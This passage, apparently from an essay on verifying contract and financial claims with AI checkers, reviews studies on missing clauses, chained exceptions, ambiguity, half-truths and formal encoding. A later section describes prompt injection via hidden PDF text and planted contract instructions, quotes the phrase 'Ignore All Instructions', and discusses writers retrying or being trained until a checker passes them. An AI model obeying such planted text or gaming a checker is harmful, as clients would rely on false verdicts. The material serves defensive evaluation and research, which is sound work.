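In the past twelve months, the Client paid $200,000 for storage and $100,000 for support. The Fees are therefore $200,000, and the amended cap is $600,000.

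### Claims that something is absent

Anyone can confirm that an agreement with five provisions has no non-compete clause by reading all five. In a 120-page contract, a checker has to go through every page to confirm the same claim, because a search engine returns the closest passages it can find, whether or not any of them is a non-compete.

If the checker goes through the contract passage by passage, small error rates add up. Suppose there are 200 passages and the checker wrongly sees a non-compete in 0.5% of those without one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is

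$$1-0.995^{200}\approx 63\%$$

The checker would then reject a true claim more often than not. Reviewing the flagged passages would remove many of these false alarms with little effort. A missed clause is more dangerous because no passage is flagged for review. The models that Yadav and Gurugubelli tested missed up to 18% of clauses, and a checker that missed clauses at the same rate would accept a similar share of false claims of absence.

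Gaps are harder still to notice when nobody names what might be missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asked them to identify the missing parts. Models that were good at spotting insertions did far worse at this. The paper's explanation is that a model can attend to words that are present but has nothing to attend to where words are missing. A claim about non-competes is easier to check because it specifies what to look for.

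Checking that a clause is absent is mostly an engineering problem, but it also requires a definition of the clause. If the agreement required the Client to buy all its storage from the Host, most lawyers would call that an exclusivity clause, but a manager who asked about non-competes would probably still want to know about it.

### Exceptions and overrides

A security breach costs the Client $1 million in repairs and $2 million in lost profits, and everyone agrees that the Host did not use reasonable efforts. What the Host owes depends on how many of the provisions the checker applies:

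| Provisions applied | The Host owes |
|---|---|
| The amended cap | $600,000 |
| The cap and the carve-out in Section 3 | $3,000,000 |
| The cap, the carve-out and Section 4 | $1,000,000 |

The last answer is right. Section 3 removes the cap, but the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision" gives Section 4 priority over Section 3. The Client therefore can't recover its lost profits. A checker that found only Sections 2 and 3 would accept a claim that the Host owes $3 million.

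The strongest models have nearly solved the problem of applying chained exceptions when they have all the rules in front of them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on an invented construction insurance policy. The policy covers property that a defect damages, but not damage that builders do only to reach the defect. For projects of £100 million or more, it also covers that second kind of damage unless the design was at fault. For projects of £500 million or more, it covers it even if the design was at fault. In April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right answer in all 74 scenarios.

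On 20 harder scenarios, four set-ups got between 18 and 20 right, and three of them got the same scenario wrong. An early clause in that scenario denied cover, so the later clause that restores cover for large projects did not apply. GPT-5.4 got it right only when it reasoned before answering. The models received the facts and the full policy, so they didn't have to find the exceptions in a long contract. A non-lawyer supplied the expected answers, and no insurance professional confirmed them.

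Changing a prompt to fix one kind of error can cause more errors of another kind. On 68 scenarios about an invented law on spacecraft crews, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected seven eligible applicants. When the prompt told it to consider each exemption separately, it rejected only four eligible applicants but approved 20 ineligible ones, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

The same model also gave 67 correct answers in April, up from 61 in March, although its name and the original prompt stayed the same. Simpson and colleagues' company, Aethis, makes a rule engine that competes with language models, so it has an interest in this finding. Still, a firm that relies on a test of a model should repeat the test from time to time.

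Sometimes the text doesn't settle which clause has priority. Suppose the amendment had read, "Notwithstanding any other provision, the Host's total liability shall not exceed three times the Fees." The agreement would then have two clauses that each override everything else, and it would be unclear whether the new cap applied to security failures. The Host's lawyer would argue from the plain words that it did. The Client's lawyer would answer that a sentence meant to help the Client by tripling the cap would not also remove the Client's best protection. A checker should report this conflict instead of choosing a side.

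Conflicts can also arise between documents. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test that plants errors in contracts, cites *Coinbase v. Suski*, in which one agreement required disputes to go to an arbitrator and another between the same parties required them to go to court. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a judge must decide which agreement governs. Someone who read only one of the agreements would have found a clear answer, but possibly the wrong one.

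### Defined terms and cross-references

"The Host's liability cannot exceed three times what the Client paid in the past year" is a plausible but incorrect summary of the amended cap. It gives "Fees" its everyday meaning, but Section 1 excludes support. The Client paid $300,000 in total, including support, so the summary implies a cap of $900,000 instead of $600,000.

A program can prevent many such errors by replacing each defined term with its definition before it compares the claim with the clause. Software can do this without human judgment as long as the drafter capitalized defined terms consistently. If another clause mentioned "fees" in lower case, a person would have to decide whether the definition applied. A person would also have to decide how much of a single payment for both storage and support counts as Fees.

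Cross-references are also hard to check mechanically. If an amendment inserted a new Section 2 and renumbered the later sections, a carve-out from the old Section 2 would lift the wrong rule unless someone updated its reference. Ordinary code can confirm that a Section 2 exists, but a checker has to compare what the two clauses do to notice that the reference no longer makes sense.

### "May", "shall" and other small words

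Changing one word can reverse a clause's meaning. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 edits of this kind to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may", swapping "insurer" and "insured", or multiplying an amount by ten. Word overlap with the originals averaged 93%. Baral then tested whether automatic measures of meaning detected the changes.

The test compares each original sentence *s* with itself, with its edited version *s′* and with an unrelated sentence *u*. If *m* is a measure's score for a pair, its sensitivity to the edit is

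$$\frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}$$

A sensitivity of 0 means that the edit didn't change the measure's score, and 1 means that the edited sentence scored as low as an unrelated one. BERTScore, a widely used similarity measure, averaged 1.000 for identical sentences, 0.982 for edited ones and 0.193 for unrelated ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.022. All seven similarity measures of this kind had sensitivities between 0.022 and 0.039. An entailment model that tested whether each sentence implied the other had a sensitivity of 0.670.

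An LLM judge from DeepSeek fell in between, with a sensitivity of 0.370. It gave the edited clauses an average of 6.69 out of 10 for keeping the legal meaning, and about one in seven got full marks. The scoring rules are partly at fault because they required the judge to deduct one point per error, and reversing a clause counts as a single error, however serious it is. The judge's sensitivity rose to 0.687 with a plainer instruction.

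The judge gave much lower scores to some edits than to others, averaging 4.72 when a duty became a permission and 8.02 when a permission became a duty. The second change could matter just as much to a client, who might break a contract by not doing something that used to be optional.

These results are a good reason not to check contract claims by similarity. They are weaker evidence that entailment models are reliable, because Baral did not test harmless rewordings. The entailment model gave identical sentences an average score of only 0.78, so it may also reject fair paraphrases.

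Comparing verbs isn't enough to check a claim about what a party must or may do. If a contract says the Client "may" inspect the Host's records, the claim "the Client must inspect the records every year" is wrong. But "the Host must let the Client inspect the records" is right, even though it also uses "must" where the contract uses "may". The contract's wording is enough to decide both claims, so this is an engineering problem, but the checker has to work out what each party owes the other.

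### Amendments and restated accounts

The claim "The Host's liability cannot exceed the Fees" matches the original Section 2, but an amendment has since put it out of date, like a statement that rests on an overruled case. The checker has to collect every amendment, apply them in date order and check the claim against the amended text.

*VersionRAG* (2025) gives several reasons why searching across versions of a document is harder for laws than for software manuals. Successive versions of a law are nearly identical, they have no list of changes, and an amendment may alter only a few words in a very long text. Contract versions are also often nearly identical, with small changes in long texts, although a separate amendment at least states what it changes.

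The amendment does not state which claims it covers. If the Host lost data in February and the Client claimed in April, the cap could be $200,000 or $600,000. The law governing the contract may have a default rule, but the five provisions do not determine which cap applies.

When a contract requires a party to follow an outside standard without naming an edition, it can be unclear which edition applies. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on contract law, states that later revisions apply by default, but it also cites a drafting manual under which the version in force at signing applies. Even if checking software had every edition on file, a lawyer would still need to choose between them.

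Companies amend their accounts too. Suppose the Supplier from earlier sections reports revenue of $451 million for 2026 and restates its 2025 revenue from $424 million to $410 million. Growth in 2026 is 10% measured against the restated figure and 6.4% against the original. Both 2025 figures are in official filings, with the same XBRL concept and period, so a program also needs the filing date to tell them apart. It can check a stated growth rate by arithmetic once the writer specifies the original or the restated figure.

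### Summaries and superlatives

A program can easily check "Products are the Supplier's largest business" by comparing the figures the accounts give for each business, but it needs all of them. If it missed one business out of twelve, it could accept the claim when the missing business was the largest.

"Lost profits are the Client's main risk" is hard to check mechanically because "main" has no agreed measure. A checker can confirm from Section 4 that the Client bears its own lost profits. Ranking that risk against others requires information about how likely each loss is and how much it would cost, which depends on the Client's business. It also depends on whether the writer would rank a likely small loss above an unlikely large one. The checker should mark as "supported" the claim that the Client bears its lost profits, and abstain on whether they are its main risk.

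Summaries can also leave things out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how well LLM judges detect omissions in notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and tested whether a judge with the transcript gave the flawed note a lower score. Eight judge designs did so for 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but for only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%.

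Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not fix this. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did help. The version that found the most omissions flagged only 36.9% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. This method may suit contracts better, because lawyers can prepare a standard list of clauses that a summary should cover. However, the list won't include a clause that nobody expected, which may be the one that most needs a mention.

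### Standards on which lawyers differ

Section 3 of the agreement lifts the cap if the Host doesn't use reasonable efforts to protect the data. A checker can confirm that rule from the text, but not the claim that leaving backups unencrypted lifts the cap, because that depends on what a reasonable host would have done, at what cost and against which threats. "Not mentioned" is a poor label for such a claim, since the agreement has a rule on the point. It would be more useful to report which standard applies and that the text doesn't settle whether the facts meet it.

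Merger agreements often let the buyer withdraw if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect", usually without a figure for how large the effect must be. Good lawyers can often disagree about whether a 30% fall in profit would be enough. Delaware's Court of Chancery first let a buyer abandon a merger on this ground in 2018, in *Akorn v. Fresenius*.

A language model will usually answer such a question anyway. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how stable these answers are, using 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers damage from a sudden "flow of water". An artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. The researchers asked 15 models in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss, for example by reversing the order of "yes" and "no" or asking whether the model agreed that the person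 was *not* covered.

The model gave the same verdict all nine times in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute.

This result is less bad than it sounds, partly because some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases. Purushothama and colleagues tested GPT-4 and 14 open models, many of them small, and excluded models trained to reason step by step. GPT-4 was much more consistent than the rest, with at least eight matching verdicts in 68 of the 138 disputes. Current models may well be more consistent than GPT-4, and a firm can easily check by asking its own questions in several ways.

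A stable answer could still differ from how people read the words. At best, GPT-4 matched the majority answer in an earlier survey of more than 1,300 Americans 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. A threshold set using the survey results helped GPT-4's score. The model strongly favoured cover for the spilled paint, while only 17% of people did.

Kevin Newsom, a US judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this assumes there is one correct answer. If informed readers are evenly divided, a checker that always gives the same answer hides a disagreement that the client needs to know about.

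Asking many models may not reveal the disagreement either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two to one between two reasonable readings. Of the 26 models, 22 gave grades in or near the majority's range. Three examiners are too few to show how common each reading is among lawyers, but the results show that models can largely agree on grades even when an expert reasonably disagrees.

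The parties could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance whose reading counts. *Generative Gap Filling* considers "Choice of Model" clauses, which name an AI model to fill gaps in a contract. It predicts that parties would run the contract through the chosen model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. A gap could then be settled by running the model instead of debating what the contract means, but only if the model still gave the same answer when a dispute arose. The changes that Simpson and colleagues recorded within a month suggest that the clause would have to name a fixed version of the model.

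### True statements that mislead

A company's operating profit rises from $60 million to $75 million, and a memo reports growth of 25%. The figure is correct, so a program that recomputed it would accept it. But the $75 million includes a one-off gain of $24 million from selling the headquarters. Excluding that gain, profit fell 15% to $51 million.

US securities law has well-developed tests for such half-truths. They apply to what companies tell investors, not to what a lawyer or analyst writes in a private memo, but they are a useful guide to what a checker would have to do. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits misstating a material fact or leaving out one that readers need to avoid being misled by what the company did state.

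In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about information sent to shareholders before a vote, the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court also described a material fact as one that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The sale of the headquarters would probably be material, because accounting for it turns apparent growth into a decline.

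A checker has to look beyond the single sentence because the total mix includes more than that. If the memo's next paragraph explained the sale, the claim of 25% growth might not mislead anyone, but a program that judges each claim alone would give the same verdict either way. It needs the whole memo to determine what the reader already knows, and the whole source to find what the writer left out.

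No percentage is small enough to guarantee that an error doesn't matter. Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, which the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued in 1999, allows a 5% rule of thumb only as a first step. It lists circumstances that can make a small misstatement material, such as when the misstatement hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit or conceals a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. Suppose analysts expected earnings of $100 million and the company reported $101 million, but the true figure was $99 million. The error is only about 2%, but it hides a missed forecast. A checker with one fixed tolerance can't distinguish this error from a harmless one of the same size, although software could apply a stricter tolerance to figures near a forecast or a loan condition.

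Statements of opinion need a different test from statements of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company told investors in a registration document for new securities that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The Court also held that an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

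A comparable claim about the storage agreement would be "We believe the Host uses reasonable efforts". A checker can't determine whether that is right, but it can search the file for an audit and warn the reader if there was none or if the only audit found serious faults.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors complained that a fuel oil storage company had not told them how a coming limit on sulphur in ship fuel might hurt its business. The Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, though other rules can require disclosure. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert.

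A claim-by-claim checker has a sentence to examine when a statement is half true, but nothing to examine when a fact is left out entirely. Only a separate test of completeness could find such an omission, and Fox and colleagues' results suggest that these tests still miss a lot.

To detect a half-truth, a checker has to work out what a reader would infer from the claim, search the source for facts that undercut that inference, and decide whether those facts are important enough to mention. The search is an engineering problem. For a claim about profit growth, for example, a program could always look for one-off gains, restated figures and divisions that shrank, but the other two steps require judgment.

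The direct evidence on how well models do this comes from outside law and finance. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models could often infer from the claim and its context alone how readers would interpret a message. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled readers, particularly when that depended on omitted information. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that misleading omissions in news previews rarely change the topic but distort what the preview implies. This is a problem for any checker that relies on overlap with the source, because a half-truth about profit still refers to the right company, period and measure.

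### Writing the contract as logic

One reply to these difficulties is to translate the contract into formal rules and let a program apply them. If the Host is liable for a loss, *D* is the part of the loss that isn't lost profits, and *F* is the Fees, the amended agreement becomes

$$\text{Host owes}=\begin{cases}\min(D,\,3F) & \text{if it used reasonable efforts}\\ D & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

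For the security breach, *D* is $1 million and *F* is $200,000, so the formula correctly gives $1 million. The formula always applies the exceptions in the same order and keeps the Fees separate from the Client's total payments. To write it, the drafter must also address questions that the text leaves open, such as whether the amendment covers a loss from February.

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) tested this approach on non-disclosure agreements. They used a language model to turn each of 95 guidelines from a company's negotiation playbook into a logical rule with a set of yes-or-no questions. The questions for one rule, for example, are whether a contract protects oral disclosures and whether it requires written confirmation of them. A model answers the questions from the contract, and the solver Z3 applies the rule to the answers. The company's legal team had verified the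 right answers for all 475 guideline-contract pairs.

| Method (both with GPT-4.1) | Accuracy | F1 for breaches of the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 75.8% | 42.2% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Asking the model directly was less accurate than a program that never reported a breach, which would have been right 86.5% of the time. PolicyGuard was also more consistent, making the same decision in all ten runs for 97% of the pairs.

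About half of the improvement came without formal logic. When Malik and colleagues added a clearer, more explicit version of each guideline to the ordinary prompt, accuracy rose from about 76% to 84%. PolicyGuard's advantage is also smaller when it is compared with newer models. On 160 of the decisions, PolicyGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an accuracy of 87.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 working from the raw guidelines had 85.0%, a difference of about three decisions. PolicyGuard did better still with GPT-4.1. The playbook and contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

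Amazon sells a service that translates a written policy into logic, then translates each statement several times and compares the versions before checking the statement against the policy. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) report soundness above 99% on their own benchmarks, meaning the service very rarely declared an invalid statement valid. Soundness doesn't measure how many valid statements the service fails to confirm.

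Formal encoding moves the judgment about what a text means to an earlier stage, where a lawyer can inspect it. In PolicyGuard, the step that makes a guideline more explicit can also extend it. One guideline covered contracts that don't require confidential documents to be labeled, and the resulting rule also covered contracts that expressly waive the requirement. That is a sensible reading of what the company wanted, but it wasn't in the guideline, and a solver would have applied a bad reading in the same way.

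Translation errors can be hard to notice. If someone swapped the two lines of the formula, the cap would apply only when the Host had been careless. Yet both versions give $300,000 for a loss of $300,000, so a test with that amount would not reveal the error. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, found errors of this type when language models translated problems into logic. Of 950 translations, 260 led the solver to the same verdict as a reference version but were not logically equivalent to it.

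In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tried one safeguard on two Texas codes. They translated the logic back into English, translated that English into logic again, and tested whether the two formal versions agreed. However, if a model mistranslates the clause in the first step, both versions can contain the same error and still agree. When Singh, Ganguly and colleagues ran a round-trip check on 488 translations, it scored a faithful translation above an unfaithful one only about 58% of the time. A model they had trained for the purpose did so 95% of the time, but it learned from reference translations, so someone first had to decide what the correct translations were.

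Even a program that translates the storage agreement perfectly needs a judgment on whether the Host used reasonable efforts. A person or a language model can supply it. If a model answers "yes" to one wording of the question and "no" to another, the program will still calculate an exact debt, but whether it is $600,000 or $1 million will depend on the wording.

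## How checkers can be deceived

Most tests of checkers use text that nobody wrote to mislead them. In practice, whoever supplies the text may gain from a wrong verdict. Suppose the Host sends the Client its storage agreement, and the Client's lawyer uses one AI system to write a memo about it and another to check the memo. The Host, which wrote the agreement, would benefit if the checker missed the clause that excludes lost profits. If the first AI system's developer trained it to write memos that pass the check, or the lawyer's software reruns it until one does, it will tend to produce claims that the checker accepts, including false ones, even if nobody intends this.

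### Text that people cannot see

A person reading a PDF sees the displayed page, while a checker usually gets the text directly from the file, which can contain words that never appear on the page. Someone can use this hidden text for *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions for a language model in material that the model will process.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that compares the text in a file with the text visible on the page. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to a language model. For each passage, it makes an image of that part of the page and runs text recognition on it. It treats any words that are in the file but not in the image as hidden.

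PhantomLint detected the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that had them, and it correctly did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. On 3,257 papers accepted by a machine learning conference, it raised three false alarms and took about 68 seconds per paper. The 113 documents were mostly CVs and research papers, and none were contracts or company filings. Murray found most of them by searching the web for stock phrases similar to those PhantomLint looks for, so the test favoured PhantomLint.

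The program compares only text that looks like an instruction, so it would miss a hidden sentence that stated a different liability cap. Comparing every word would catch such a sentence, but all three false alarms came from text recognition errors, and a full comparison would probably produce many more.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) ran a larger test in *CrackedPDFs*, using 29,322 one-page PDFs they generated, a third of them with hidden instructions. Their main detector combines features of the file's structure with the extracted text. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the other 1,946. Meta's PromptGuard filter, which received only the extracted text, caught about a quarter. Detectors that used only the file's structure also did badly.

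The main detector was much weaker on some hiding methods that were not in its training data. For one such method, it scored the altered file higher than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Real contracts are also longer and more varied than these generated pages.

False alarms matter a lot here because hidden instructions are presumably rare. If 10 out of 10,000 contracts contained them, a detector that wrongly flagged 4% of clean files, as this one did, would raise about 400 false alarms. At PhantomLint's rate, there would be about nine.

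A checker could instead use only text recognised from the displayed pages, so it would never receive hidden words. But every recognition error would then be in the text it uses, and a misread digit in a liability cap could do as much harm as a hidden sentence.

### Filters that flag ordinary contracts

Planted instructions can also be visible but buried in a long contract. Many document systems use small models as filters to detect them. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven such filters on 683 contracts from their own company, Ivo AI, which sells contract review software, and on the 510 public contracts in CUAD. They also added nine kinds of instruction to 60 contracts from each collection. The instructions told reviewing software what to conclude, what to leave out or which text to rely on.

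These are the results for six of the filters and for a simple program that searches for five patterns of words:

| Filter | Clean contracts flagged, Ivo | Clean contracts flagged, CUAD | Instructions caught, Ivo | Instructions caught, CUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
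| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2-22M | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Five text patterns | 0.3% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The false alarm rates use each vendor's own threshold. For the catch rates, Heimann and colleagues reset the filters' thresholds to allow false alarms on 1% of clean contracts. No filter beat the five patterns on both measures, mostly because the filters did so badly. The patterns look for stock phrases and caught two of the nine kinds of instruction, so anyone who avoided those phrases would get past them.

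One reason for the false alarms is that the software split each contract into chunks, typically 13, and flagged the contract if any chunk scored above the threshold. A small error rate per chunk therefore added up to a larger one per contract, as it does in a passage-by-passage search for a missing clause.

Contract language adds to the problem. Chatbot users rarely have a good reason to paste in a document full of commands and overrides, but a contract consists largely of them. Section 4 of the storage agreement, for example, begins "Notwithstanding any other provision" to override other text. Heimann and colleagues scored 504 sentences that varied in purpose, addressee and style. An ordinary "notwithstanding" opening raised the ProtectAI v2 score almost as much as a stock attack phrase did.

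Most of the other filters hardly reacted to legal phrasing, but they were also bad at distinguishing harmful instructions from harmless ones. The best of them flagged harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than a harmless one in the same style, and no other filter exceeded 14 points. DistilBERT and deepset flagged almost any passage longer than about two dozen tokens, so the wording of the contract barely mattered.

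General language models did far better when Heimann and colleagues prompted them to consider whom an instruction targets and what effect it would have. Claude Opus 4.8 gave every altered contract a higher score than the clean original and raised no false alarms. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as good at detection, but it flagged a harmless request to AI reviewers about 80% of the time. When Opus checked only what Haiku had flagged, the two models together caught 90% of the planted instructions without those false alarms, for less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

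Haiku's false alarm rates of 1.67% and 5.00% match one and three contracts out of 60, so the Claude models were probably tested on only the 120 contracts chosen for the planted instructions. Opus raised no false alarms, but with only 120 contracts its true rate could still be two or three per cent. Heimann and colleagues also wrote the nine instructions themselves and did not adapt them to get past Claude. They tested whether a filter notices an instruction, but not how often the instruction would have changed a checker's verdict.

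### False statements of authority

A contract can mislead a checker without giving it instructions. Heimann and colleagues also inserted statements that a question had already been settled or was outside the scope of the review. The filters were useless against these statements. The Claude models caught some of them, and Haiku caught more than Opus.

A contract may include a statement that a lawyer has approved a clause or that some terms are in a side letter. A filter that looks for commands won't catch such statements, because they look like ordinary contract terms, and they are sometimes true. The contract alone can't show whether the approval or the side letter exists. The checker should treat the statement as an assertion by the other side and answer from the clause that creates the obligation. If Section 2 contains a cap, an approval elsewhere in the document doesn't remove it. If the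 contract refers to a side letter, however, the checker should ask for the letter or abstain.

Wrong information can mislead a checker even when nobody planted it. Kumar and colleagues found that errors in automatically extracted facts made every checker they tested perform worse.

### Claims that exploit a weakness

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 ways of attacking systems that check claims against a collection of documents. Of these, 38 alter or invent the claim, 13 alter or invent the evidence, and two create new pairs of claim and evidence. The attacks on evidence assume that someone can tamper with the collection. This is easier with a contract, because the counterparty may have written the whole contract.

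Some changes that count as attacks could easily happen by accident. When researchers rewrote claims in a conversational style, one search system found 72% of the relevant documents, down from 90%. A lawyer who puts a clause into plain English for a client may cause the same problem. Models were also tested on new pairs of claims and evidence, in which certain wordings no longer went with certain verdicts as they had in the training data. Accuracy dropped by more than 20 points, to below 60%, apparently because the models had learned to guess the verdict partly from the claim, without using the evidence.

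The survey found defences against only 13 of the 53 attacks. It also found no common standard for evaluating attacks. Studies differ in the models they attack, the measures they use and how much they let an attacker change, so their published success rates can't be ranked. Much of the work uses claims about Wikipedia and models that are now old, and the survey leaves out attacks aimed only at entailment models. It is therefore more useful as a catalogue of weaknesses than as an estimate of how often a contract checker would fail.

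### Drafts that try until they pass

An honest writer can defeat a checker by persistence. Suppose a system drafts a summary of a clause, checks it, and drafts again if it fails. Let *p* be the chance that a draft is right, τ the chance that the checker passes a right draft, and *f* the chance that it passes a wrong one. Among drafts that pass, the share that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p\tau+(1-p)f}$$

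A summary that passes on the fifth attempt is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first, because the clauses that need five attempts are mostly the hard ones. Suppose that half the clauses are easy, with an 80% chance (*p*) that a draft is right, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. If the checker passes 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, 21% of the summaries that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 65% of those that pass only on the fifth. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts because, for a given clause, it makes no difference if every draft has the same chance of being right.

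In mathematics, *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that answers accepted by an automatic checker were more often wrong when they had taken more attempts. Human experts rechecked the accepted answers and judged 28% of them wrong after two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. Two language models also rechecked the answers. One found roughly half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter as many, so a firm that audited its accepted drafts with another model might badly underestimate how many were wrong.

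*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training a model to write mathematical proofs, points out that when a system keeps searching until its checker accepts an answer, a false accept ends the search with a wrong answer, while a false rejection only prolongs the search. The system therefore required unanimous approval from two versions of its checker, each of which judged a proof eight times. In a test, one version alone had accepted eight wrong proofs, and adding the second reduced this to two. A third version also gave those two proofs full marks all eight times.

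More runs of the same checker would not have helped. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that repeated calls on the same draft are not independent. If a checker accepts a particular wrong claim 70% of the time, a majority vote of nine runs will accept it about 90% of the time. Repetition reduces random variation, but the vote usually returns the verdict the checker gives most often, which may be wrong.

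### Judges that favour their own model's work

Many systems use the same model to write and to check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how this affects yes-or-no verdicts. They used requirements that ordinary code can test, such as whether a text contains commas or a program gives the right output. When an output failed a requirement, some models acting as judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it than if an unrelated model had. On the programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own output as an unrelated model's. It was also the most accurate judge on that test, with 97% of verdicts right, so both error rates behind that ratio were probably small.

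Even without any preference for its own work, a model that misunderstood a requirement when it wrote a program will probably misunderstand it again when it judges the result. The same would apply to a model that misread a carve-out when it wrote a memo.

Newer models show a similar bias in rankings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the gap by only 0.09 places, so hiding names offers little protection. The study doesn't include a completed review by doctors, so it can't show whether a model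 or the rest of the panel judged an answer more accurately.

Other studies disagree about how widespread the bias is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early measurements for counting a model as biased when its answers really were better. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias either way.

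Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, which removed writing style from the comparison. The judges' preference for their own choices disappeared when they didn't know who had made each one. But they gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

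Style may explain much of the disagreement. A checker given one short, standardised claim may be less biased than a judge ranking whole answers, because it has less style to respond to. Splitting a memo into claims would not correct a shared misreading of the contract, though.

### How much a second model adds

Using a different model as the checker is the obvious remedy, but different models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on a test in which judges choose the better of two answers. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average error rate is about as informative as that of this many independent judges:

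$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The results on 400 pairs of answers were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
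| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judge models come from different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A vote among them was barely more accurate than one of them alone. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent, but the larger panel was less accurate than those three.

Checking with a different type of model doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, the decision model described earlier. Giving copies of one model different roles provides even less independence. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's contract test, debate between the roles left the number of content mismatches almost unchanged.

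Comparing models with each other cannot reveal the errors they share. Gun shows why with simple algebra. Suppose two models extract the same amount. Each result is the true value *Y*, plus an error *c* that both models make, plus an error of its own:

$$Z_a-Z_b=(Y+c+e_a)-(Y+c+e_b)=e_a-e_b$$

Comparing models' answers does not reveal an error that all the models make, however large it is. In Gun's study of debt covenants, letting the models count limits stated in exhibits raised the share of filings that each one flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but changed the disagreement between any two of the four models by at most 0.3 points. Someone who monitored only disagreement would hardly have noticed that the models had been missing the exhibits. To catch such errors, a person has to read some of the documents on which all the models agree.

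### Checks that the writer cannot learn

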